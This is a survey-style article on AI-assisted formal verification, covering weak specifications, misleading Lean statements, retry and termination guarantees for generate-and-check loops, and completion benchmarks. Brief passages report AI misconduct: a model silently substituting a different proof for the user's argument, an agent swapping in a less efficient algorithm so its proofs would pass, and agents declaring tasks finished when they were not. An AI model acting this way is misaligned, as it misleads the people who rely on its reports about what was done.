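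The 1.9% is a less reliable measure of vacuity than the 94.7%. Vempaty and colleagues got the 1.9% by searching each postcondition for the name of a predicate or function in a separate specification file. The search would miss a complete specification that contains no such name, such as "r = 2·x" for a program that doubles x. It would also pass a postcondition that uses a predicate that is always true.

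Most of the HumanEval programs were good. Of the 1,640 attempts, 92.6% passed the benchmark's original tests and 77.4% passed a larger suite. But the evidence for their correctness came from these tests, and a report that Dafny had verified 99.1% of the programs would have suggested much more than the tests showed.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. A specification can pass this check and still be too weak. In their example, a program has to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative answer, so the program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still meet the specification.

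VCG produced fully verified programs in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one set of Rust problems and in 1,545 of 6,870 on another. Of these verified programs, 11.48% in the first set and 14.82% in the second failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could explain others.

Vempaty and colleagues tested the specifications more directly by turning each one into a program and checking whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They ran this and some related checks on the 1,316 programs from the second set that had both a proof and a clean run on the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. For the rest, the code had passed its tests, but the specification or another part of the package had failed a check.

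### lean-zip

A good specification of one part of a program leaves the other parts unchecked. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. They also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, gives back the original. In a later version, shown in a June presentation by Lean, the caller chooses the size limit.

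This theorem is useful, but it would also hold if both functions copied the data unchanged. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original or to follow the zlib format, though lean-zip did pass zlib's test suite. It covers decompression only for files that lean-zip compressed, so it may not cover a file written by an attacker.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on discovering that the code was verified, and then had Claude fuzz it. After almost 106 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It had found two other bugs.

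The first bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made it crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, computing the sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more, which can overwrite other data in memory. Every Lean program that stores bytes this way used this code.

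The archive reader had no specification, and the runtime is part of the trusted base, so neither bug contradicts what the agents proved. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore proposes dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and stating which properties of which program have been verified. For example, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It worked on the compiled code, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong results.

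### A proof that is not about Goldbach's conjecture

Mathematical statements are usually much shorter than software specifications, but a single symbol can change what they mean. Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For even n ≥ 6, this is equivalent to saying that there are two odd primes p and q with p + q = n.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version in Lean. It replaces the equation with

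(p + q) − n = 0.

The two conditions would mean the same thing with ordinary subtraction, but Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 is 0. The new condition therefore means only that p + q is at most n. The pair (3, 3) satisfies it for every n of 6 or more, because 6 − n is then 0.

Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, a version of the comparator tool, where it passed all six kernel checks. This result was correct, since the statement is true and the proof has no gaps or extra axioms. Karazoupis then tested whether 3 + 3 equals n for 999,998 even numbers, and the equality held only for n = 6.

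This mistake makes the statement weaker than the conjecture, so the checker accepts a proof of it. Other mistakes make a statement too strong. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the blog Xena, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A loop that accepts only proofs would never release one for this statement. If the loop also accepts disproofs, it could release a valid disproof, which a careless reader might mistake for a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

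### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers, written by an internal model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because of errors. None of those three came with Lean code.

Buzzard proposes tests for whether the Lean code that comes with an AI-generated paper shows that the paper is correct. The reader first finds the main theorem in the Lean code and compares it with the theorem in the paper. The reader then compiles the code and checks the axioms and the kernel's result as described earlier.

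Of the 290 theorems from OpenAI that came with Lean code, about 38 fail Buzzard's first test because the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper gives a prose proof of the whole conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the machine-checked proof of this corollary impressive in itself, but Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

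By mid-November, nobody had systematically applied the tests to the other papers. Buzzard had no reason to think those papers would fail. If the statements match and the code passes the remaining checks, the theorem is proved.

### The proof in prose and the proof in Lean

When a paper and its Lean code state the same theorem, they may still prove it differently. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a simple example, the claim that

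p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had checked the claim, but the user's own argument was still wrong.

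They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The paper's argument sums terms that shrink like 1/k³, while the Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative. Elsewhere, the two versions have different bounds with different proofs.

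Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the prose proof is wrong. The gap matters to someone who wants to use an intermediate result. A mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, for example, relies on the prose alone.

They attribute this to the model's generate-and-check loop, whose specification does not require the proof to follow the paper. If the paper's argument has a mistake, the loop even favors replacing it.

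Even if the Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would still have to confirm that the translation is faithful and that it matches the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result applies to a method that must work for every text, so a careful reader may still be able to resolve the ambiguities in a particular paper.

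### Reading the statement instead of the proof

People who only want to know whether a theorem is true can read its statement and leave the proof to the kernel. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives this answer to the worry that Lean proofs are tedious to review. The strongest example is the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had already examined.

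*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that makes such reading easier. It lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the source paper, and marks any hypothesis the paper doesn't state. The source paper's author can then go through the list without reading the proofs. In one case, the proofs and definitions took up about 26,000 lines.

The reply works less well when a short statement depends on long definitions. Mathlib does not yet define everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One attempt to state it in Lean needed more than 10,000 additional lines.

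The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it, and the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the code's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the list.

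Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof rules out only mistakes that make the statement false. If a definition were so loose that it covered every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless, as with the altered Goldbach conjecture.

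Short statements can mislead readers too, as the contradictory hypotheses about the Fresnel integrals did. Software may not have a short statement to read. Keles points out that databases have well-defined interfaces, but the quality of a user interface is partly a matter of taste, so no single formal definition of correctness could cover it.

The number of statements is also a problem. DeMillo and Lipton, in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution" because mathematicians do not have enough attention to examine them all. Since 1979 they have argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this an appeal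 to authority and says he won't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them.

These are good reasons to want people to understand the proofs, but they give little reason to doubt a theorem whose statement someone has checked. Reading the statements of 372 problems is far less work than reading 722 papers, and people can do much of it in advance because the problems are older than the proofs. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project already collects Lean statements of open problems. Once experts have reviewed a statement, comparator can test any later proof against it.

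## What would guarantee completion: retries, time limits and assumptions about the model

With a reviewed statement and a sound checker, the generate-and-check loop never releases a bad output, but it may run forever because an arbitrary model might never produce a proof that passes. A limit on the number of attempts guarantees that the loop stops, but guaranteeing that it releases an answer requires an assumption about the model.

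### Stopping after N tries

The simplest change is to limit the number of tries and abstain when they run out:

```
repeat at most N times
    x := any string
    if check(x) then release x and stop
abstain
```

The number of tries left falls by 1 on each pass and can't fall below 0, which is the kind of decreasing quantity that a termination proof needs. It works for any model because it measures the remaining budget, not how close the model is to an answer. If CAPPED is this program, then

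wp(CAPPED, it released an x satisfying the specification, or it abstained) = true

wp(CAPPED, it released an x satisfying the specification) = false.

A loop limited to N attempts always terminates, and it is totally correct for a weaker specification that permits abstention. It gives no better guarantee of completing the task than an unlimited loop, because the model may return N strings that the checker rejects.

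The first line also assumes that every call returns. Liu makes the same assumption in proving that an agent loop with at most n rounds ends whatever the model does. A model that never stops producing text would violate this assumption, so the program needs its own clock. If it stops waiting for each model call and each check after one minute, 100 tries take at most 200 minutes, plus the program's own small delays. The clock is then part of the trusted base.

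A cap on rounds also limits cost. In Liu's theorem, the maximum cost is the number of rounds times the highest price of a call, so 20 rounds at $0.01 cost at most $0.20. But a round can contain both a model call and a tool call, and Liu allowed 40 calls when testing the theorem on an agent with 20 rounds. The agent used 15 calls. The price of a call can also rise during a run, because agents usually resend their whole history every round, as Afoud and Wu point out in *VReAct* (2026). If each round adds one page, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pages over 20 rounds.

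Afoud and Wu designed an agent in which ordinary code enforces a limit on rejections. Every run ends with either an answer that passed the checks or an abstention that names the level of checking that failed. They tested parts of the design with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions that require combining four facts. Ten runs with neither checks nor a step limit kept calling the same tool until the model's provider cut them off. With the checks, 8 of 10 runs answered correctly and 2 abstained.

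This evidence is thin because the ten runs were five questions asked twice, and the second pass repeated the first exactly. The improved version also blocked repeats of an identical action, which may have prevented the endless runs even without the checks. When Afoud and Wu added a planning step, only 1 of 10 runs produced an answer and the other 9 abstained. The guarantee of termination held for both versions.

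### Fairness

One weak assumption, *fairness*, is enough to guarantee that the unlimited loop finishes. Fairness means that if an acceptable output remains possible on every call, the model eventually produces one. The loop ends if the checker accepts that output.

The idea comes from programs in which several processes take turns. A process is *weakly fair* if it eventually acts whenever it stays able to act. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write rules for how teams of agents coordinate, and a program called TLC to search those rules for deadlocks, where the agents all wait for one another. The rules include the assumption that every agent is weakly fair, but this had no effect on the results because *TraceFix* checked only safety properties, not whether the agents would ever finish.

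Weak fairness would not have guaranteed completion. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can either approve work or request revisions. An agent that always requests revisions is weakly fair because it takes all its turns, but the work never ends. Guaranteeing completion requires fairness about what the agent chooses as well as when it acts.

Fairness is also of little use for setting a time limit. A fair model may fail a million times before it succeeds, so a loop capped at N attempts can still end in abstention, however large N is. No one can test the assumption either, because fairness is itself a liveness property, and we can't establish from a finite log that a model lacks it.

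### Independent attempts

Probabilities give more usable results. Let pₙ be the probability that attempt n produces an output the checker accepts. Suppose the attempts are independent and no pₙ equals 1. The probability that the first N attempts all fail is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

The loop succeeds with probability 1 exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite:

- If the sum is infinite, we can use the fact that 1 − p is at most e⁻ᵖ. The product is then at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + … + p_N), which shrinks to 0 as N grows.
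- If the sum is finite, the rates from some attempt onward add up to less than ½. The chance that any of those attempts succeeds is below ½, so they all fail with probability above ½. The finitely many earlier attempts also have a positive chance of all failing. Multiplying the two gives a positive chance that the loop never succeeds.

It is therefore not enough for every attempt to have some chance of success. Take pₙ = 1/(n + 1)², so that the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each factor of the product is

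1 − 1/(n + 1)² = n(n + 2)/(n + 1)².

Most of these terms cancel when we multiply them, leaving (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)). For N = 2, for example, 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3. As N grows, the product approaches ½. Half of all runs therefore never succeed, although success is possible on every try, and those runs also violate fairness.

The table shows the probability that every try so far has failed, for three patterns of success rates.

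| Tries | 5% on every try | pₙ = 1/(n + 1) | pₙ = 1/(n + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If try n succeeds with probability pₙ = 1/(n + 1), the loop eventually succeeds with probability 1, but the average number of tries is infinite. That average is the sum of the probabilities that the loop is still running after 0, 1, 2, … tries, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and this sum grows without limit. If every try has a 5% chance of success, the average is 20 tries.

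Success rates could fall in this way if failed attempts stay in the prompt and lead the model to repeat its mistakes. Attempts may also not be independent. Afoud and Wu's second pass matched their first because they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero. Retrying with an unchanged prompt under those conditions achieves nothing.

The attempts don't have to be fully independent, though. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, whatever happened on the earlier ones, the chance of N failures in a row is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.05 and N = 100, this bound is about 0.6%.

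To choose N, a designer needs a value for p, because knowing only that p is greater than zero doesn't justify any particular limit. Getting the failure rate below 1% takes 90 tries if p is 0.05 and 4,603 if p is 0.001.

### Tasks with no chance of success

Some tasks have p = 0. A task may have no solution, as with factoring 8053, which is prime. The checker may reject every solution the model can write, or the shortest proof may be longer than the model's maximum reply.

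Suppose p is 0.05 for nine tasks in ten and 0 for the rest. After 100 tries per task, the loop has failed on 10.5% of the tasks. After 1,000 tries, the failure rate is 10.0%, and more tries can't bring it below 10%.

On average, a single try succeeds 4.5% of the time across all these tasks. Someone who used 0.045 in the formula would predict that only 1.0% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 tries, about a tenth of the true figure. The average success rate on single tries therefore doesn't show how much retries will help.

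A long series of failures on one task also doesn't show that the model can't complete it, since a model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### The 4/δ theorem

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about how long it takes to produce verified software with a language model. The pipeline has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and proving the program correct with an automatic solver. The system retries any stage that fails, and the theorem assumes each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same fixed probability δ.

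Let m be the average number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − δ the stage starts over, so m = 1 + (1 − δ)m. This gives m = 1/δ, so the four stages together take 4/δ attempts on average, or 8 when δ = 0.5.

The calculation is correct, but the paper also calls 4/δ a "worst-case ceiling", and it is an average. For δ = 0.1, the average is 40 attempts. In 42% of runs, fewer than four of the first 40 attempts succeed and the pipeline is still unfinished, so a time limit of 4/δ would stop those runs too early.

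The theorem also has a part about long runs, and this part is wrong. It puts the probability of needing more than k attempts at no more than α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant that doesn't depend on k. For δ = 0.1, α is at most 40 under the usual ways of measuring a matrix, so at most 0.15% of runs should need more than 97 attempts. In the paper's own simulations, about 1% did. The correct probability is that of fewer than four successes in k attempts:

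Σ (k choose j) δʲ(1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j = 0, 1, 2, 3.

Its last term grows like k³ relative to (1 − δ)ᵏ, so no constant α works for every k.

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials in which every run reached verification, but these were simulations that didn't involve a language model. A program drew a random waiting time for each of the four stages, using δ as the chance of success, and added the four times together. It did this 10,000 times for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. The whole experiment took 0.10 seconds of computing time. For δ = 0.1, the average total was 39.876, against a predicted 40. This confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show whether a real model has a fixed δ, because the simulation assumed one. The paper leaves tests on real models to future work.

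Its evidence for realistic values of δ is a table of published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88. But a success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show that δ is fixed. Suppose a system proves half of a set of theorems in one attempt. If every theorem has a 50% chance of being proved on each attempt, ten attempts will leave about 0.1% unproved. If the system always proves the same half and never the other half, ten attempts will leave 50% unproved.

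The pipeline in the theorem also never goes back to an earlier stage. If the model writes a program that compiles but contains a mistake, no invariant will let a sound solver prove it correct. The last stage then has no chance of success, and the system repeats it forever. A real system would have to return to the first stage, which requires a different calculation.

### Assuming that every step succeeds

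The strongest assumption is that every model call does what it is asked to do. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption when checking agent workflows, which are written plans that divide a task into steps. Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish each later step's precondition. For example, the check fails if a step reads a data field that no earlier step creates.

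The check relies on the *LLMExec* assumption that if a step's precondition holds, the model "can produce" a result that satisfies the postcondition. Read literally, this is angelic choice, so the check shows only that a successful run is possible. To conclude that the workflow will succeed, we would have to assume that the model *does* produce such a result every time. A 20-step workflow whose steps each succeed independently with probability 0.95 succeeds only 36% of the time.

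Once the agent has run, Wang and colleagues compare each step's actual result with its postcondition instead of relying on the assumption. They use Lean where the condition is exact, ordinary programs for conditions such as whether a web address works, and a language model for conditions stated only in English. These checks can identify which step failed. They also built a tool that rewrites workflows that passed the original check but produced wrong results, so they clearly expect the assumption to fail sometimes.

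A consistent plan makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Across five models and two benchmarks, workflows that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than workflows that failed it.

### Loops without a limit

Some developers leave out even the counter. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that can repeat model calls, tool calls or similar steps with no effective limit. Its tool, which analyses code without running it, found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

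Hou and colleagues don't count a loop's exit as a limit if the exit depends on the model's output. This is the right standard for an arbitrary model, which may never produce the output that ends the loop. A limit also has to cover the whole cycle. If an agent may take ten turns but an outer loop can restart it indefinitely, the total number of turns is unlimited.

The largest group, with 17 cases, was retries without a cap. In a project called LiteRAG, a generate-and-check loop with no counter asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can read the reply and accepts the plan. In an NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a request for a real answer to the conversation and calls the model again. The conversation grows on each pass, so each retry sends the model more text than the last.

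The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the sample, though the tool may have missed others. The study doesn't show that these loops often run forever. A capable model usually returns a readable plan within a few attempts, so a developer could use such a program for months without noticing that its loop has no limit. An attacker who can influence the model's input could keep the loop going and make it expensive. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large bills for model use.

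### Who decides that the task is finished

For *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 well-known agent frameworks, finishing in September. In 13 of them, the model usually signals the end of a run. In three, the framework's own code does, and the documentation for the remaining one was inconclusive. The sample wasn't random, so these numbers don't show how common each design is overall.

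| What ends the run | Example | Does it end the run for any model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL | No |
| The model replies without calling a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | No |
| The model calls a special finishing tool | smolagents | No |
| The workflow reaches a stop event | LlamaIndex Workflows | Only if the workflow can't cycle forever |
| A counter reaches its limit | Semantic Kernel | Yes, if every call returns |

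Many frameworks end ordinary runs when the model signals that it has finished, and use a counter to stop the rest. Vercel's AI SDK, for instance, stops after 20 steps by default if the model hasn't finished.

A model can also end a run too early. In one customer-service task, an agent had to raise a phone's connection speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The speed was only 27.5 when the agent announced that it was done, and the run stopped.

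To measure such errors more generally, the researchers asked models to label each reply to a customer with the current stage of the task, and compared the labels with the actual state of the system. GPT-5.5 was right 87.3% of the time once the task was complete but only 11.5% midway through, mostly because it named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra also named earlier stages, but mainly at the end of a task. After the researchers removed some extra formatting from its replies, it was right every time midway through a task, but it recognised a completed task only 48.1% of the time. If the label controlled the loop, GPT-6 Astra would often keep working after finishing the task.

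An agent framework can record a run as finished when the agent stopped without completing the task. In OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, a reply that contains text but no tool call ends the run with the status "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. OpenHands has a separate status for stuck agents, but an agent that stops acting halfway through is still marked "finished". Counting finished runs in these logs will therefore overestimate completion.

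In 483 of the 835 agent configuration files that Liu surveyed, the agent had no tool for ending its own run. Of these, 300 used a framework that handles stopping elsewhere, 95 had only a cap on the number of rounds, and 88 had no stopping rule that Liu could find. The last figure may be too high, because developers sometimes put settings in the program's code instead. Liu inspected 50 reported errors of various kinds by hand and found the supposedly missing setting elsewhere in 23 cases.

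Liu counts searching the model's output for an agreed phrase as a stopping rule, but Hou and colleagues would not count it as a limit. The phrase is still useful if it only triggers the checker. When the phrase appears, the program can check the result, release it if it passes, and otherwise have the model continue until the counter runs out.

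## How often current systems complete their tasks

Nobody has proved that a real model meets any of these assumptions, so we have to measure how often systems complete their tasks. The result depends on which tasks a system attempted, how much time and money it could spend, and what its checker accepted. Some of the clearest measurements come from writing programs with machine-checked proofs, because a proof assistant or verifier determines what counts as a success.

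### From 2025 to 2026

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They kept 10,868 specifications after quality checks. For most tasks they allowed five attempts, passing the verifier's errors back to the model after each failure. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages because the sets of tasks differed and because Dafny and Verus have an automatic solver that fills in much of the proof.

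Completion rates rose quickly in 2026. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested a system called Aria on existing libraries of Coq proofs. In August, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing and verifying whole software repositories. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used competitive-programming problems, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) used theorems from existing Lean projects.

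| Tasks | Model | Limit per task | Checker | Completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria: 4,257 lemmas from the Iris library | Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 retries | Coq | 4,257 | 380 hours of model time |
| Vero: 43 repositories, code and proof | GPT-5.5 | 90 minutes | Lean | 27 | At most 65 hours of running time |
| VeriContest: 1,325 theorems | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 official checks and 3 hours | Lean | 1,325 | $1,792 |
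| VeriSoftBench: 100 of its 500 theorems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 samples (target) | Lean | 100 | $62 |

### Every theorem in VeriContest

VeriContest, published in May 2026, has 1,007 problems, each with a Rust program and a specification for Verus. GPT-5.5, the best model in the original tests, wrote a proof that Verus accepted on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues later used Rust-Prover, a verifier they had built, to translate the programs and specifications into Lean. This produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them.

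One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number. It repeatedly removes the last digit of one variable, cur, and adds it to the end of another, res. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof needs the loop invariant that continuing from the current pair always gives the expected answer. Opus found this invariant without access to the benchmark's own proof, and finished in about two minutes.

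The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The slowest took 70 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but this isn't a first-attempt success rate, because the agent could test drafts in Lean without limit outside the official checks. No proof needed more than 7 of the 40 official checks allowed.

The rise from 13.95% to 100% came with a newer model, a different way of working and a different proof language. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It failed on only one, so the move to Lean probably explains little of the improvement.

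The result also depends on whether the translation weakened any of the specifications. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. Agents reviewed or checked another 211 and found no errors. The remaining 138 belonged to groups from which the researchers reviewed only a sample.

Since the kernel checks every proof, a cheap model can try each theorem first. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although some of Luna's sessions had no recorded cost. The median time per proof rose from 3 minutes to 32, partly because of interruptions.

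### How the acceptance rule changes the score

Lwin's results on VeriSoftBench depend more clearly on what counts as a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low effort, solved 93 of the 100 tasks for $69 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and a separate reviewer, the same model solved all 100 for $62. That score includes successes from documented retries.

The benchmark accepts a proof that uses existing lemmas from the project, even if those lemmas contain gaps or depend on extra axioms. Allowing only Lean's three standard axioms lowers the score from 100 to 88. An independent checker accepted 63 of the 69 proofs it checked.

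The number of tasks solved also depends on the software around the model. In another coding agent, OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 67 tasks at the same effort setting. Claude Fable 5 solved 96 tasks for $157 in Claude Code, but 86 for $2,011 in Numina-Lean-Agent, which followed a different procedure.

Lwin also ran Claude Opus 5 on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university math competition problems. The model solved every problem, at an average cost of $4.72. Bursuc and colleagues report that in August 2025 Seed-Prover, a leading system, had solved just over half of them.

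### How many retries Aria needed

Aria is a generate-and-check loop in which Claude Code writes the proofs and Coq checks them. The agent keeps the whole conversation when it retries, so its attempts aren't independent.

| Library | Lemmas | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, a logic for programs that share memory | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt, safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 |
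| reglang, a theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |

Aria eventually proved every lemma in the table. Earlier systems had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

The first-attempt success rate alone is a poor guide to how many retries to allow. Aria needed an average of 0.51 retries per Iris lemma, but one lemma needed 28, so a limit of 27 would have left at least one lemma unproved. If every attempt at every lemma had a 79.2% chance of success, the average would have been 0.26 retries, and it is very unlikely that any of the 4,257 lemmas would have needed more than ten. Some lemmas were therefore much harder than others.

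A limit on retries is also a poor guide to how long a proof will take. The slowest proof in the study, from reglang, needed only four retries but took 5.8 hours.

### Whole repositories

A Vero task is a small software project with several modules. It has 63 specifications on average, and the agent must prove all of them, because the code may violate any that are left unproved. In the main version of the benchmark, the agent also writes the code.

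| Model and effort setting | Fully solved, writing code and proofs | Fully solved, writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, very high | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, very high | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

At its very high setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of all the specifications when it also wrote the code. If each proof had succeeded independently with that probability, an average repository would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of being fully solved. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 43 repositories because its failures were concentrated in the other 16. Nine of those each had more than ten unproved specifications.

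Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository often depended on the same few missing invariants. Finding one of these invariants lets the agent prove many specifications, while more attempts at a single specification may achieve nothing. Every model failed on the same ten repositories in both versions of the benchmark.

These results are already somewhat old, since newer models have replaced all those in the table. The 90-minute limit also limited what some models could complete, as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when time ran out.

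Agents usually settled on their code in the first half of the run and rarely returned to it when a proof got stuck. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model plan the program and its proof together. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the largest of the rest has a simple proof by induction, while one that keeps a running maximum needs an extra lemma covering every possible starting value. Planning the two together raised solve rates by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two ordinary methods.

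Code that is easier to verify can be less efficient. In five Vero runs, the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications. With the original algorithms, the same agents proved only 201. The specifications did not require the code to be fast.

### Large projects

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a large project can depend on the way agents divide the work. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because Claude's agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which others, so agents can choose what to prove next.

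With the graph, the agents finished in 11 days. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, which Anthropic rechecked at the end. According to SiliconANGLE, several dozen agents produced 6 billion tokens in total, or about 200,000 for each of these theorems.

Anthropic's project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries was easier to split into separate tasks. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each fuzz test starts from a chosen entry point in a library, and Claude turned such tests into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size.

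According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a formal model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, and they do not cover code that the entry points never reach.

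Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports roughly 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. We can't calculate a completion rate from the 123 successes without knowing how many libraries Claude attempted.

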